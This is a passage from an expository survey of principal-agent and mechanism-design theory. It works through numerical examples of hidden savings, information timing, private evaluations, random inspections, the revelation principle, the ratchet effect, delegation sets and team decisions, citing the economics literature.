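| Full information | Assets, effort and the agent's spending | Efficient | Efficient |
| Hidden action | Assets and the agent's spending | Too low | Somewhat distorted |
| Hidden savings | Assets and the agent's initial wealth | Lower still | Efficient, given his pay |

When only the agent's action is hidden, the principal can stop him from saving, which makes it easier to motivate him. Most of the inefficiency is in his effort, and a smaller part is in the timing of his spending. When his savings are also hidden, she can't stop him from saving, and he spreads his spending over time as he likes. She can then motivate him only through his pay, so his effort becomes more distorted.

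The contract must now track the agent's marginal utility of spending as well as his promised value, because this determines how much he gains from secretly saving a little more. Exponential utility keeps the calculation manageable, since wealth does not change his attitude to risk. When savings are hidden, ruling out small deviations might not rule out large ones, so Williams derived a candidate contract and then proved that the agent would follow it.

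All three contracts can consist of a constant share of output, a constant flow of pay and a constant tax on savings. When savings are hidden, the tax is zero. In that case, if a unit of effort produces a unit of output and the product of risk aversion, the interest rate and the variance of output is 1, the agent should receive two thirds of output, and he works at two thirds of the efficient level. The share would be only half if the principal were risk-neutral, but here she also dislikes risk and gains by passing more of it to the agent.

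Williams lets the agent refuse only at the start, and after that neither party can leave. *Stochastic Linear Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Game with Overlapping Information* (Shi, Wang and Xiong, 2018) also changes the hidden-savings problem, by giving output one disturbance that both parties see, one only the agent sees and one only the principal sees. Each party then has information the other lacks, so each must estimate what the other knows. The paper obtains an explicit solution by replacing exponential utility with quadratic payoffs.

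## When does more information, or earlier information, make the principal worse off?

A person who decides alone cannot lose by learning more beforehand, as long as the information is free, because she can act as if she had not received it. In terms of Witsenhausen's fields, a finer field lets her keep every strategy she had and use new ones. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one noisy signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, if a reviewer judges 90 per cent of jobs correctly, reversing one in four of her verdicts at random gives the same evidence as a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time, so nobody deciding alone would do better with the second reviewer.

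In a game, the agent can respond to what he knows the principal knows. She can still ignore the information, but he need not believe that she will.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, used a bargaining game to test whether people will forgo information that would hurt them. Two players, A and B, each demand part of 100 points. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. A demands first. If he knows that B will see his demand, he can ask for 99, because she then does best to take the remaining 1. If he knows that she won't see it, they effectively move at the same time, and Poulsen and Roos assume that they settle on 50 each. So B should choose not to look if A learns of her choice before making his demand. If he doesn't learn of it, she gains nothing by staying ignorant and should look.

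The participants played 15 rounds with changing partners. When A could see B's choice, the share of B players who avoided looking rose from under 40 per cent at first to over 85 per cent by the end. When A could not see it, only 18 per cent avoided looking on average. B players earned 46.3 points when they had openly chosen not to look and 31.2 when they had chosen to look. Those who looked did much better than the theory predicts, because A players demanded only 63 on average. Higher demands were risky, as in a version where B always saw the demand, about 70 per cent of B players rejected a demand of 80, although this left them with nothing.

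Seeing the other player's action first hurts B here because she can't commit to a response, whereas it helped the principal who could commit by announcing an incentive strategy. If B could commit to rejecting any demand above 1, she would want to see A's demand, and she would get 99.

Better information can also help or hurt the other player. Başar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, compared two games without commitment. In one, two rival firms each have a noisy estimate of demand, and a more accurate estimate raises a firm's own average profit and lowers its rival's. In the other, two players want to cancel out a random disturbance, and each bears the cost of their own correction. Better information for either player lowers the costs of both. If the players are otherwise alike, the better-informed one has the higher cost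 because that player makes the larger corrections. No player in either game loses by being better informed, but Başar and Ho cite a 1973 example by Ho and Blau in which both players do better when both know less.

### Telling the agent how he is doing

In a contract, the harm to the principal often comes from what the agent learns. Suppose the agent in the running example does two jobs and the principal pays him after the second. Two separate bonuses of 2.5 would leave her with 2 × 6.75 = 13.5. She could instead pay a single bonus B only if both jobs succeed.

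If the agent learns nothing between the jobs, he gets 0.81B − 2 by doing both carefully, 0.45B − 1 by doing one carefully, and 0.25B by doing neither carefully. Careful work on both is best for him if B is at least 25/7, or about 3.57. The smallest such bonus costs the principal 2.89 on average and leaves her with 15.11.

Now suppose he sees the first result before he starts the second job. After a failure he can no longer earn the bonus, so he does the second job quickly. After a success, careful work on the second job gives him an expected payoff of 0.9B − 1. Careful work on the first job raises his chance of success there by 0.4, at a cost of 1, so he chooses it only if 0.4(0.9B − 1) is at least 1. The bonus must therefore rise to about 3.89.

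| What the agent knows before the second job | Contract | How he works | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.57 for two successes | Carefully on both | 15.11 |
| First result | 3.89 for two successes | Carefully on the first, and on the second if the first succeeded | 14.45 |
| First result | 3.57 for two successes | Quickly on the first, and carefully on the second if the first succeeded | 10.39 |
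| Nothing, or first result | 2.5 for each success | Carefully on both | 13.5 |

The principal loses 0.66 between the first two rows, of which 0.40 is lost output from the second job and 0.26 is extra pay. The third row shows what happens if the result leaks and she has not adjusted the bonus. She could also keep the agent careful after a first failure by paying him 2.5 if the second job succeeds. But he would then lose less by failing the first job, so the bonus for two successes would have to rise to about 5.28, and she would be back at 13.5.

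These figures compare particular contracts and do not establish the best contract for either case, but they show why the agent's ignorance helps the principal. An agent who doesn't know the first result needs enough reason to work carefully only on average across the possible results, whereas an agent who knows it needs enough reason after each one. The principal can look at the first result herself, as long as she can keep it from the agent. If she delegates to a program, she may be able to leave the result out of its inputs.

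Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied the same effect in lasting relationships. They distinguished three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reports. If the partners observe each other's actions exactly, the three changes are equivalent. If they see only noisy results, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster reports make it harder when the rate is already low. Partners who receive reports in batches, like the principal in Radner's long reviews, seldom have to punish bad luck.

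### Evaluations that only the principal sees

Often only the principal can judge the work. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, describes an analyst who writes a report for his boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how useful she found it. As with the private checks described earlier, she would always call the report bad if that saved her the bonus. The amount she pays therefore cannot depend on her verdict, although the amount the agent receives must.

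One solution is for the principal to put money, say 2.5 per job, into a fund that goes to the agent if she reports a success and is destroyed if she reports a failure. She pays the same either way, so she has no reason to lie. The agent works carefully but still fails with probability 0.1, so the average loss is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 per job, or 0.5 for two jobs reported separately.

She can avoid half of that waste by reporting only once, after both jobs, and destroying 25 if both have failed. An agent who does one of the jobs quickly raises the probability of two failures from 0.01 to 0.05. This costs him 0.04 × 25 = 1 on average, exactly what he saves by working quickly. The average waste is now 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 for both jobs. The same threat motivates him on both jobs, but only if the principal says nothing in between. If he learned that the first job had succeeded, he could no longer be punished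 and would do the second one quickly.

Fuchs proves that, over any fixed number of periods, the best contract destroys money only after the worst possible sequence of results, and that the expected waste does not grow with the number of periods. But the sum at stake does grow. With ten jobs in the example, the fund would have to hold 2.5 billion, so the parties would soon not have enough money to make the threat.

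In a relationship with no fixed end, firing the agent replaces burning money, because it destroys the gains from future cooperation. Fuchs shows that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts that pay a constant wage above the minimum the agent would accept, with no bonuses and no feedback until she fires him. She should base the decision to fire him on his whole record. She can't keep him completely ignorant, though, because he learns something each day from still having a job.

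Levin analysed this problem only for contracts in which the principal reveals her evaluation every period. Fuchs finds that such contracts are generally not the best available, particularly when the parties are patient. If the principal instead reviews the agent at fixed intervals and lengthens these as the parties become more patient, the result approaches what they could achieve if she saw his effort. A principal with two agents can also promise a prize to whichever does better. Since she must pay one of them, she gains nothing by lying and need not destroy anything.

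The agent may have his own impression of how the work went. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that the waste increases with the correlation between his evaluation and the principal's, and approaches the level in Fuchs's model as the correlation disappears. In the example with two jobs, if the agent could tell exactly what the principal had seen, she would need a separate threat for each job, and the waste would return to 0.5. They also find that, of two agents with equally many good evaluations, the one who improved should be rewarded more than the one who declined, because otherwise an agent who thought he had started well could relax.

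More accurate monitoring can lower the agent's productivity and leave the principal worse off, even with the best contract for each level of monitoring. Zhu (2019) shows this in a model where the principal privately observes evidence of the agent's effort and makes reports that nobody can verify. The agent's pay and job depend on those reports.

### Information that undermines a threat

The results so far assume that the principal can commit to a contract. If she can't, she may be better off without information that would tempt her to be lenient. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer 1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken his incentives by making the principal's threats less credible.

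The running example illustrates this with a few additions. Suppose four agents in five are competent, and each agent knows whether he is. A competent agent does the first job as before, while an incompetent one always fails. The second job takes no care. It is worth 10 if a competent agent does it and nothing otherwise. Staying on for the second job is worth 3 to the agent, but the principal can replace him with a new agent, who is competent with probability 0.8. After a failure, she can also pay to find out whether the agent is competent.

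If finding out costs 2, the principal doesn't do it. An agent who has failed is competent with probability 0.29, so keeping him is worth 2.9 to her and replacing him is worth 8, and she dismisses everyone who fails. Careful work costs a competent agent 1 and raises his chance of being kept on by 0.4, which is worth 1.2 to him, so he works carefully. Before wages, the principal gets an average of 16.64 from the two jobs.

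Suppose the cost falls to 0.5. If the principal learns that an agent who failed is competent, keeping him gives her 10 instead of 8. Even if she expects competent agents to be careful, the chance of learning this is worth 0.57 to her after a failure, so she pays to find out. Competent agents then keep their jobs whether they succeed or fail, so they work quickly. She gets 13.3, and would get only 13.6 if the information were free. She would like to announce that she will dismiss everyone who fails, whatever she learns, but nobody would believe her.

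According to Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), letting the parties base a contract on more variables can't hurt if they can commit not to renegotiate, since they can write a contract that ignores the additional variables. If they may renegotiate, it can hurt, because information may come out too early and lead them to rewrite terms that were useful only while in force. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that limiting the information the principal receives can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he knows.

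### Seeing the action but not its consequence

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat distinguished information about an expert agent's action from information about its consequences. The agent earns no bonus but wants the principal to think he is able. Information about consequences encourages him to make good decisions, while information about his action can encourage him to do what an able agent would be expected to do.

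Suppose an adviser must choose between options A and B, and A is right in 70 per cent of cases. Half of all advisers are able and always recognise the right option. The others recognise it 80 per cent of the time, and no adviser knows which kind he is. If advisers follow their own judgement, they are right in 90 per cent of cases.

If the principal sees only the choice, advisers no longer follow their own judgement. If they did, able advisers would choose A 70 per cent of the time and the others 62 per cent, so she would believe an adviser was able with probability 0.53 after seeing A and 0.44 after seeing B. An adviser whose judgement favours B therefore chooses A to protect his reputation. Everyone ends up choosing A, which is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the principal learns nothing about who is able.

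If the principal sees only whether the adviser's choice was right, the adviser looks best by being right, so he follows his judgement even if she rarely finds out. If she also sees which option he chose, he follows his judgement only when she learns the consequence at least 21 per cent of the time. A principal who learns the consequence in, say, 10 per cent of cases would therefore get better advice if she could not see his choice.

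This differs from the running example, where the principal did best when she saw how the agent worked, because she knew which action she wanted. The adviser's task is to use information only he can see, so she cannot judge from his choice alone whether he did it well.

### When to inspect

An agent who knows when the principal will inspect his work can work carefully only then. Suppose he does one job each weekday. Inspecting a job costs her 0.5, and she can pay him only for careful work that she finds by inspecting. If she always inspects on Friday and pays 1 for careful work, he works carefully on Friday and quickly on the other four days. She gets 27.5 a week. If she instead inspects each job with probability one fifth and pays 5 when she finds careful work, he works carefully every day. She still makes one inspection a week on average, but now gets 39.5.

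The inspections must also remain unpredictable. If the principal picked one day at random each week, the agent would relax for the rest of the week once the inspection was over. Drawing separately each day keeps the chance of an inspection at one fifth, whatever has happened before.

Fixed inspection dates also have an advantage when the principal needs inspections to keep her knowledge up to date as well as to motivate the agent. Suppose her daily loss from being out of date equals the number of days since the last inspection. Her total loss over a gap of T days is then T²/2, so two gaps of five days lose her 25, whereas gaps of two and eight days lose her 34. Random inspections produce uneven gaps, so they are worse for keeping her up to date.

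*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models inspections that both motivate an agent and inform the principal. The agent's hidden effort gradually changes the quality of what he produces, and inspections reveal that quality and so determine his reputation. If inspections serve only to motivate him, the principal should make them at random, at a constant rate. If she mainly wants information, a fixed date can be better, and when both purposes matter, the best policy may combine a fixed date with random inspections. Because quality lasts, even a predictable inspection gives the agent some reason to work beforehand. That incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away.

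### Releasing information over time

The principal may know something about the task that would discourage the agent if he learned it too soon. Suppose a task takes either two days or five, and only the principal knows which. The agent bears a cost of 1 a day and receives 4 when he finishes. He would do the short task, but he would refuse the long one if he knew at the start that it took five days.

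If the two lengths are equally likely and the principal says nothing, the agent expects the task to take 3.5 days, so he starts. If he has not finished after two days, he has three days left and 4 to gain, so he carries on. The task therefore always gets done. If the principal had told him the length at the start, it would have got done only half the time.

Silence fails if the probability of a short task is only 0.2, because the agent then expects the task to take 4.4 days and refuses. But the principal can commit to a rule for what she will reveal. If the task is short, she says nothing. If it is long, she tosses a coin and tells him so only if it lands heads. When he hears nothing, the probability of a short task rises to one third and the expected length falls to four days, so he is just willing to start. He finishes the task in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent under full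 disclosure.

Ely and Szydlowski (2020) analyse this kind of policy in *Moving the Goalposts*. In their model, the principal first reveals enough to make the agent optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, she tells him later, once he has done enough that finishing is worthwhile. An agent with a hard task would rather not have started. The policy also requires commitment. When the task is hard, the principal would always prefer to stay silent at the start, but if she always did, her silence would no longer make the agent more optimistic.

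A principal who can commit for the whole game may also threaten to withhold later information. Tang and Subramanian give a two-stage example in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*. At each stage, only the principal knows which of four actions are safe, and an unsafe action gives both players −1,000. Two actions are safe at the first stage. The principal gets 1.01 from one and 1 from the other, while the agent gets 1 from the first and 500 from the second. At the second stage their interests coincide, and a safe action is worth about 1 to each. She announces that she will reveal the safe actions at the second stage only if he chose the action she prefers at the first. If he disobeys, he must guess at the second stage and expects to lose about 499.5 there, which cancels nearly all of his 500. He therefore obeys, which lowers his first-stage payoff by 499 and raises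 hers by 0.01.

Tang and Subramanian regard this as an abuse of commitment. A public health authority, for example, should not withhold information about an epidemic from people who ignored its earlier advice. They therefore study a principal who commits to only one stage at a time. At each stage she chooses what test to run and must publish the test and its result truthfully. They prove that this game always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which both players act only on their current beliefs about the state. In the two-stage example, the agent's first choice does not affect those beliefs, so the principal cannot punish him for it, and he takes the 500.

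## What if the agent knows something the principal does not?

The agent may know something the principal does not about the cost of the task, the agent's skill or, if the agent is an automated system, how far its goals match the principal's. The principal can learn such facts from the agent only if the terms she offers make it worthwhile for the agent to reveal them.

Suppose a task is worth 4 to the principal and costs the agent either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The principal can see whether the agent does the task, but only the agent knows its cost. If she knew it too, she would pay him exactly that cost and keep 2 on average. Since she doesn't, she can offer 3, which he always accepts, and keep 1. Or she can offer 1, which he accepts only if his cost is 1, and keep 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. She prefers to offer 1, even though the task then goes undone when it costs 3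 and a gain of 1 is lost. She accepts that loss to avoid paying 3 to a low-cost agent, who would collect a rent of 2.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

The principal could set a fixed price, ask the agent for a report, offer him several contracts to choose from, or bargain with him for weeks. By the revelation principle, she does not need to examine every arrangement, because a direct rule can achieve any outcome that she could reach in an equilibrium of another arrangement. Under a direct rule, the agent reports what he knows, a trustworthy mediator tells him what to do, and his best strategy is to report honestly and obey.

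The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle, in 1973, and Roger Myerson with the most general one. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the proof in words. It starts with any arrangement and an equilibrium of it, in which the players may lie and disobey. A mediator asks each player for the truth, then works out which lies the players would have told and how the original arrangement would have responded. The mediator recommends to each player the action that player would have taken next. A player who could gain by deceiving this mediator could also have gained by changing strategy in the original arrangement, which no player can do in an equilibrium.

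When the agent both reports and acts, the principal has to deter lying, disobedience and the two combined. Suppose that in the running example careful work costs half of all agents 1 and the other half 3, and that the principal sees only whether the work succeeds. She tells agents who report a cost of 1 to work carefully and promises them 2.5 for success. She tells those who report 3 to work quickly for no pay. A high-cost agent who is honest and obedient gets 0. He does worse if he claims a cost of 1 and works carefully, which gives him 0.9 × 2.5 − 3 = −0.75, or if he reports honestly but works carefully, which gives him −3. But if he claims a cost of 1 and then works quickly, he gets 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

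The general condition therefore compares honesty and obedience with every lie followed by the best possible disobedience. Let p(a | r) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a after report r. Let u(θ, r, a, a′) be the expected payoff of an agent whose true type is θ (here, his cost) when he reports r, hears the recommendation a and does a′. For every θ and every r, the rule must satisfy

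Σₐ p(a | θ) u(θ, θ, a, a) ≥ Σₐ p(a | r) maxₐ′ u(θ, r, a, a′).

Myerson formulated this problem in 1982. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) describes his solution as a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and extends it to principals with infinitely many possible actions.

In the example, the cheapest way to meet the condition is to promise the high-cost agent 1.25 as well. The principal could instead offer everyone 2.5 for success and ask for no report. Low-cost agents would then work carefully and high-cost agents quickly, and average pay would be the same. The table shows the principal's average payoff under four information structures when success is worth 10 to her.

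| | She sees how he worked | She sees only the result |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows his cost** | 7 | 5.88 |
| **Only he knows his cost** | 6.5 | 5.25 |

Myerson's example shows that it matters who sees the reports. A seller values an object at 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at 100 or 20. Each value is equally likely, and each party knows only their own. If a mediator always sets the price halfway between the reported values, a seller with a value of 0 expects a profit of 30 if he is honest and 45 if he claims 80. To keep both sides honest, the mediator must sometimes block a good trade. Under the best symmetric plan, the object changes hands with probability 5/6 when the values are 0 and 20 or 80 and 100, so a worthwhile sale fails one time in twelve overall. Even this plan requires confidential reports. If a seller with a value of 0 learned that the buyer had reported 100, he would get 50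 from honesty and about 67 from lying.

### Several stages and several agents

*Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) extended the analysis to games in which players repeatedly learn, report and act. Many later economists cited it and then considered only direct rules. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that this can leave out some outcomes under sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium and requires beliefs after an unexpected event to be consistent with everyone making rare mistakes.

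In their example, Player 1 picks A, B or C, where C is always bad for her, and then sees one of two equally likely signals, n or p. The mediator picks A or B, and Player 1 gains if their picks differ. Player 2 learns whether the picks differ and can punish Player 1, but he is willing to only if he is sure she picked C and saw p. The mediator wants to recommend A or B at random and then pick the action it recommended, using the threat of punishment to keep Player 1 obedient.

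A direct rule cannot make this threat credible. Player 1 would never obey a recommendation to pick C, so the mediator never makes one. If she picked C by mistake, she would report whatever made punishment least likely. An instruction to punish is therefore no evidence that she saw p, and Player 2 ignores it. Adding one message solves the problem. The message is a promise to disregard Player 1's later reports, which the mediator sends only by a rare mistake. After receiving it, she has no reason to lie. Player 2 can then attribute an instruction to punish to an honest report of C and p, followed by a second mistake in which the mediator acted on the report despite the promise.

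Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that the principle does hold for sequential equilibrium in games with a single agent, with only hidden information, or with only hidden action. For other games they offer a shortcut, which is to delete the actions that no reasonable belief could justify and then find the Nash equilibria in which everyone is honest and obedient. These equilibria give the same outcomes as sequential equilibrium with unrestricted communication.

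A direct rule can also have several equilibria, and honest reporting may be just one of them. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the principal assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. The optimistic leader described earlier made a similar assumption about ties.

### Private information that changes over time

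How much the agent can earn from private information depends on when he gets it. Suppose the two parties in the first example sign a contract before the agent learns whether the task will cost 1 or 3. The principal charges him 2 at signing and promises to pay 4 if he does the task. He will do it whatever it costs. His expected cost is 2, so he expects to make 4 − 2 = 2, which just covers the fee. She keeps 2, the same as if she could see the cost herself, compared with only 1.5 when he knew his cost before signing.

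Eső and Szentes (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Dynamic contracting*. The principal pays no rent for the part of the agent's later information that he could not have predicted when he signed. In their working paper, they add that she can collect as much revenue from a given plan as if the contract could depend on that information. Both parties must be risk-neutral over money. In the example, the agent must also be able to pay the fee in advance and bear a loss of 1 if the cost turns out to be 3. An agent with no money would keep some of the rent.

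Usually the agent knows something at the start, and it helps him to predict what he will learn later. Suppose the principal orders q units in each period, which are worth 4q − q²/2 to her, and each unit costs the agent θ(t) in period t. He knows θ(1) when he signs, while she knows only that it is uniform between 0 and 1. After that,

θ(t) = ρθ(t−1) + noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far today's cost predicts tomorrow's. If she could see his cost, she would order 4 − θ(t) units.

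An agent whose initial cost is slightly lower than another's, by an amount d, can imitate him. He then saves d on each unit in the first period, ρd on average in the second, ρ²d in the third, and so on. Every unit that the principal orders from agents with high initial costs therefore adds to the rent of all those with lower ones. To limit these rents, she orders

q(t) = 4 − θ(t) − ρᵗ⁻¹θ(1).

The last term is the distortion. With ρ = 0.5 and an initial cost of 0.8, she orders 0.8 units too few in the first period, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The shortfall would disappear after the first period if costs in different periods were unrelated, and it would be the same in every period if the cost never changed.

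Pavan, Segal and Toikka's *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2014) calls the effect of the agent's present information on his later information an impulse response, and shows that it determines both the rents and the distortions in a much wider class of problems. Different impulse responses also explain why the best contracts differ between two earlier models. Besanko (1985) studied a cost process like the one above and found that the distortion persists in every period. Battaglini (2005) let a buyer's type switch between high and low, and found that the distortion ends for good once the type has been high. In other cases the distortion can grow before it shrinks.

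Gradual learning also makes it easier to keep the agent honest. He must report each piece of information before he knows the next, so he has fewer ways to lie than someone who knows everything at the start. Pavan and colleagues conclude that the principal can carry out more plans than if he learned everything at once. They assume that her contract binds her throughout. Without that commitment, she could exploit what he had told her.

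### The ratchet effect

Suppose the task, worth 4 each time, can be done once in each of two periods, with no discounting, and the agent's cost of 1 or 3 stays the same. If the principal commits to a price of 1 in both periods, she gets 1.5 per period on average, or 3 in total. This plan is time-inconsistent because after a refusal she knows that his cost is 3 and would like to raise her offer.

If the principal can set a new price after each acceptance or refusal, a low-cost agent has reason to hide his cost. Suppose she first offers 2. If he accepts, he gains 1 but reveals that his cost is 1, so she offers 1 next and he gains nothing more. He cannot always accept in equilibrium, because a refusal would then convince her that his cost was 3. She would offer 3 next, and he would gain 2 by refusing. He cannot always refuse either, because she would then learn nothing from a refusal. She would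 offer 1 in the second period, and he would have done better to take the 2.

In equilibrium, the agent accepts half the time. After a refusal, the probability that his cost is low is one third, which makes the principal indifferent between offering 1 and offering 3, and she chooses each half the time. Her randomising makes him willing to randomise too. She gets 2 in total, and a lower first offer gives her at most 2.25.

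Her best choice is to offer 3 in the first period. Both kinds of agent accept, so she learns nothing and keeps 1. In the second period she offers 1 and gets 1.5 on average, for a total of 2.5. More work gets done than under commitment, and the pair's total gain rises from 3 to 3.5. But a low-cost agent now gains 2, compared with nothing under the binding price.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the planners who raised a factory's target whenever it beat the previous one. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed it in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), where a regulator can commit to only one period at a time. They also identified the opposite danger, that an inefficient firm may take generous terms meant for an efficient one and then leave. If the second period in the example counts twice as much as the first, the principal would have to offer 5 in the first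 period to persuade a low-cost agent to reveal himself, because the agent could gain 2 × 2 = 4 by hiding his cost. A high-cost agent would also accept the 5 and then refuse the next offer.

The usual revelation principle does not cover a principal who can commit only to short-term rules, because she would learn too much from an honest report. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, develop a substitute. The agent reports to a device that determines both what happens now and how much the principal learns, so she can choose to stay partly ignorant. This does not help her in the example, where no such device gets her more than 2.5, but it gives economists a standard way to search for her best short-term rule.

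### Delegation without payment

Often the principal cannot pay for good choices or charge for bad ones. For instance, a ministry may let an agency set a safety standard without being able to make the agency's budget depend on the standard. The principal can still decide which actions to permit, and the set of permitted actions is called the delegation set. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) studies this problem.

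A delegation set leads to the same action as a direct rule. If the action depends only on the agent's report, he will send whichever report leads to the action he likes best, so the principal can instead list the actions the rule allows and let him choose.

Suppose only the agent sees the state θ, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The principal wants an action equal to θ, the agent wants θ + 0.25, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. If the principal chooses the action herself, she picks 0.5 and expects to lose about 0.083. If she gives the agent full freedom, his action is always 0.25 above θ and she loses 0.0625. If she lets him choose any action up to 0.75, she expects to lose only about 0.042.

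The cap helps the principal when θ is above 0.5. When θ is below 0.5, the agent takes his preferred action and she loses 0.0625, as before. When θ is above 0.5, he would prefer an action above 0.75, but the cap limits him to 0.75. The average of θ in those cases is also 0.75, so the cap is the action she would choose if she knew only that θ was above 0.5. With a general bias b, the best cap is 1 − b. As b grows, the agent gets less freedom, and once b reaches 0.5 the principal does just as well by deciding alone.

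The principal must commit not to overrule the agent. If he chose 0.5, she would infer that θ was 0.25 and want to change the action to 0.25. He would expect this and exaggerate. Suppose he could only advise her, and told her whether θ was below or above some number x. She would then choose the middle of the range he named, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For his advice to be honest, he must be indifferent between these two actions when θ is x, so his preferred action, x + 0.25, must lie halfway between them, at x/2 + 0.25. That is true only if x is 0, and then the advice contains no information. Finer advice fails for the same reason, so she loses 0.083, as if he had said nothing.

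Sometimes it is better to forbid moderate actions. Suppose the agent wants to move only a quarter as far from 0.5 as the principal does, so that he prefers 0.6 when θ is 0.9. If he can choose freely, her expected loss is about 0.047. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks the one on the same side of 0.5 as θ, because it is nearer to his preferred action, and her expected loss falls to about 0.021. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) shows when the best delegation set is an interval and when it has gaps. With a uniform state and preferred actions that are linear in it, gaps help if the principal's preferred action responds more than twice as strongly to the state as the agent's does.

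### Quotas and earned discretion

With several decisions to delegate, the principal can restrict their total and leave each one to the agent. Suppose he faces n independent problems like the one with a bias of 0.25, and sees all the states before he acts. She requires only that his actions average 0.5. He would like to raise every action by 0.25, but raising one now means lowering another. His best response is to choose

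aᵢ = θᵢ + (0.5 − θ̄),

where θ̄ is the average of the states he sees. His bias has disappeared from the formula. The principal's expected loss per decision is 1/(12n), which comes only from the chance that the states do not average 0.5. With two decisions this equals the 0.042 from the best cap, and with ten it is about 0.008.

The principal need not know the size or direction of the bias, as long as it is the same for every decision. Alexander Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) looks for rules that protect her against the worst preferences an agent might have. In several settings, the rule is a budget of this kind, a quota for each action, or a requirement to rank the cases. Agents with quite different preferences then behave as if they shared hers. An agent who favoured some cases over others, however, could satisfy the average and still help his favourites. Frankel later adapted quotas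 to long relationships with discounting, where a permission is worth more used today than next year.

A quota can also work when decisions arrive one at a time. Suppose each project costs the principal 3 and returns 4 if it is good and 1 if it is bad, with equal odds. The agent sees which it is and cares only about the return, so he wants to approve every project. If she lets him, she loses 0.5 per project on average, so she would do better to forbid a single project. With two projects, she could let him approve at most one. If the first is good, he approves it. If it is bad, he waits and approves the second, which has an expected return of 2.5. She gains 1 in the first case and expects to lose 0.5 in the second, so her average gain is 0.25.

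After the agent has waited, the principal would like to cancel the permission, since the next project loses her 0.5 on average. If he expected that, he would use the permission on the first project, good or bad. In a continuing relationship, she may keep her word because she wants him to keep judging projects honestly. In *Repeated Delegation* (2020), Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos study this case without commitment. The agent earns the right to future projects by turning down bad ones, but the principal can promise only a limited amount because she would break a larger promise. In the best equilibria, he eventually loses autonomy. Decisions become less flexible, and fewer bad projects go ahead.

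In Yingni Guo's *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (2016), an agent decides how long to continue a risky project. He values its successes more than the principal does and starts with private information about its prospects. Her best rule is to start from a fixed belief that the project is good, update it after each success or period without one, and make him stop when it falls to a cutoff. He therefore gets more discretion when the work goes well. Suppose a good project produces a success once a month on average and a poor one every two months. If the starting belief is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.2, he initially has about 2.8 months, and each success extends the deadline by about 1.4 months. An agent who is initially pessimistic may stop before the deadline, while a very optimistic one has to stop sooner than even the principal would want if she knew what he knew. Guo shows that this rule,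 unlike the permission in the two-project example, is time-consistent.

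## Does information still matter when principal and agent want the same thing?

Most of the losses described so far arose because the agent and the principal wanted different things, but two parties with identical goals can still do badly if each has to act without knowing what the other knows. Economists call a group whose members share one payoff but have different information a team. The theory dates from the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner circulated *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) as a discussion paper. Members of a team need no bonuses, fines or binding promises, because none of them gains by lying or shirking.

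Take a firm that sells in two towns. The principal chooses the deliveries to one town and the agent chooses the deliveries to the other. Let x and y be the amounts by which demand in the two towns exceeds its usual level, and p and a the amounts by which the principal's and the agent's deliveries exceed theirs. The two demands are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both parties receive

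2xp + 2ya − p² − a² − pa,

where the last term is the strain on a shared warehouse when both deliveries are large.

If both parties see both demands, their best choices are p = (4x − 2y)/3 and a = (4y − 2x)/3, which give them 2.67 on average. If each sees only the demand in their own town, the best rules are p = x and a = y, and the average falls to 2 because neither knows to send less when demand in the other town is high. If they see neither demand, they get 0.

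According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner also asked how much information to collect when collecting more takes longer. In the example, exchanging demand figures raises the average payoff by a third. If the delay reduced that higher payoff by more than a quarter, the two would do better to act at once on what they already knew.

### When nobody can improve alone

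Control theorists call a Nash equilibrium in a team person-by-person optimal, as *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes. It need not be the best outcome. If two friends each get 2 from meeting in the park and 1 from meeting in the café, both going to the café is an equilibrium because neither gains by going to the park alone.

Radner proved in 1962 that this cannot happen in a large class of static teams, where no member's action affects what another member sees. The main condition is that the shared cost is smooth and convex in the members' actions. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) gives the remaining technical conditions, one of which later authors relaxed because it excluded some applications. If costs are also quadratic and all uncertain quantities are normally distributed, the best rules are linear.

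### Witsenhausen's counterexample

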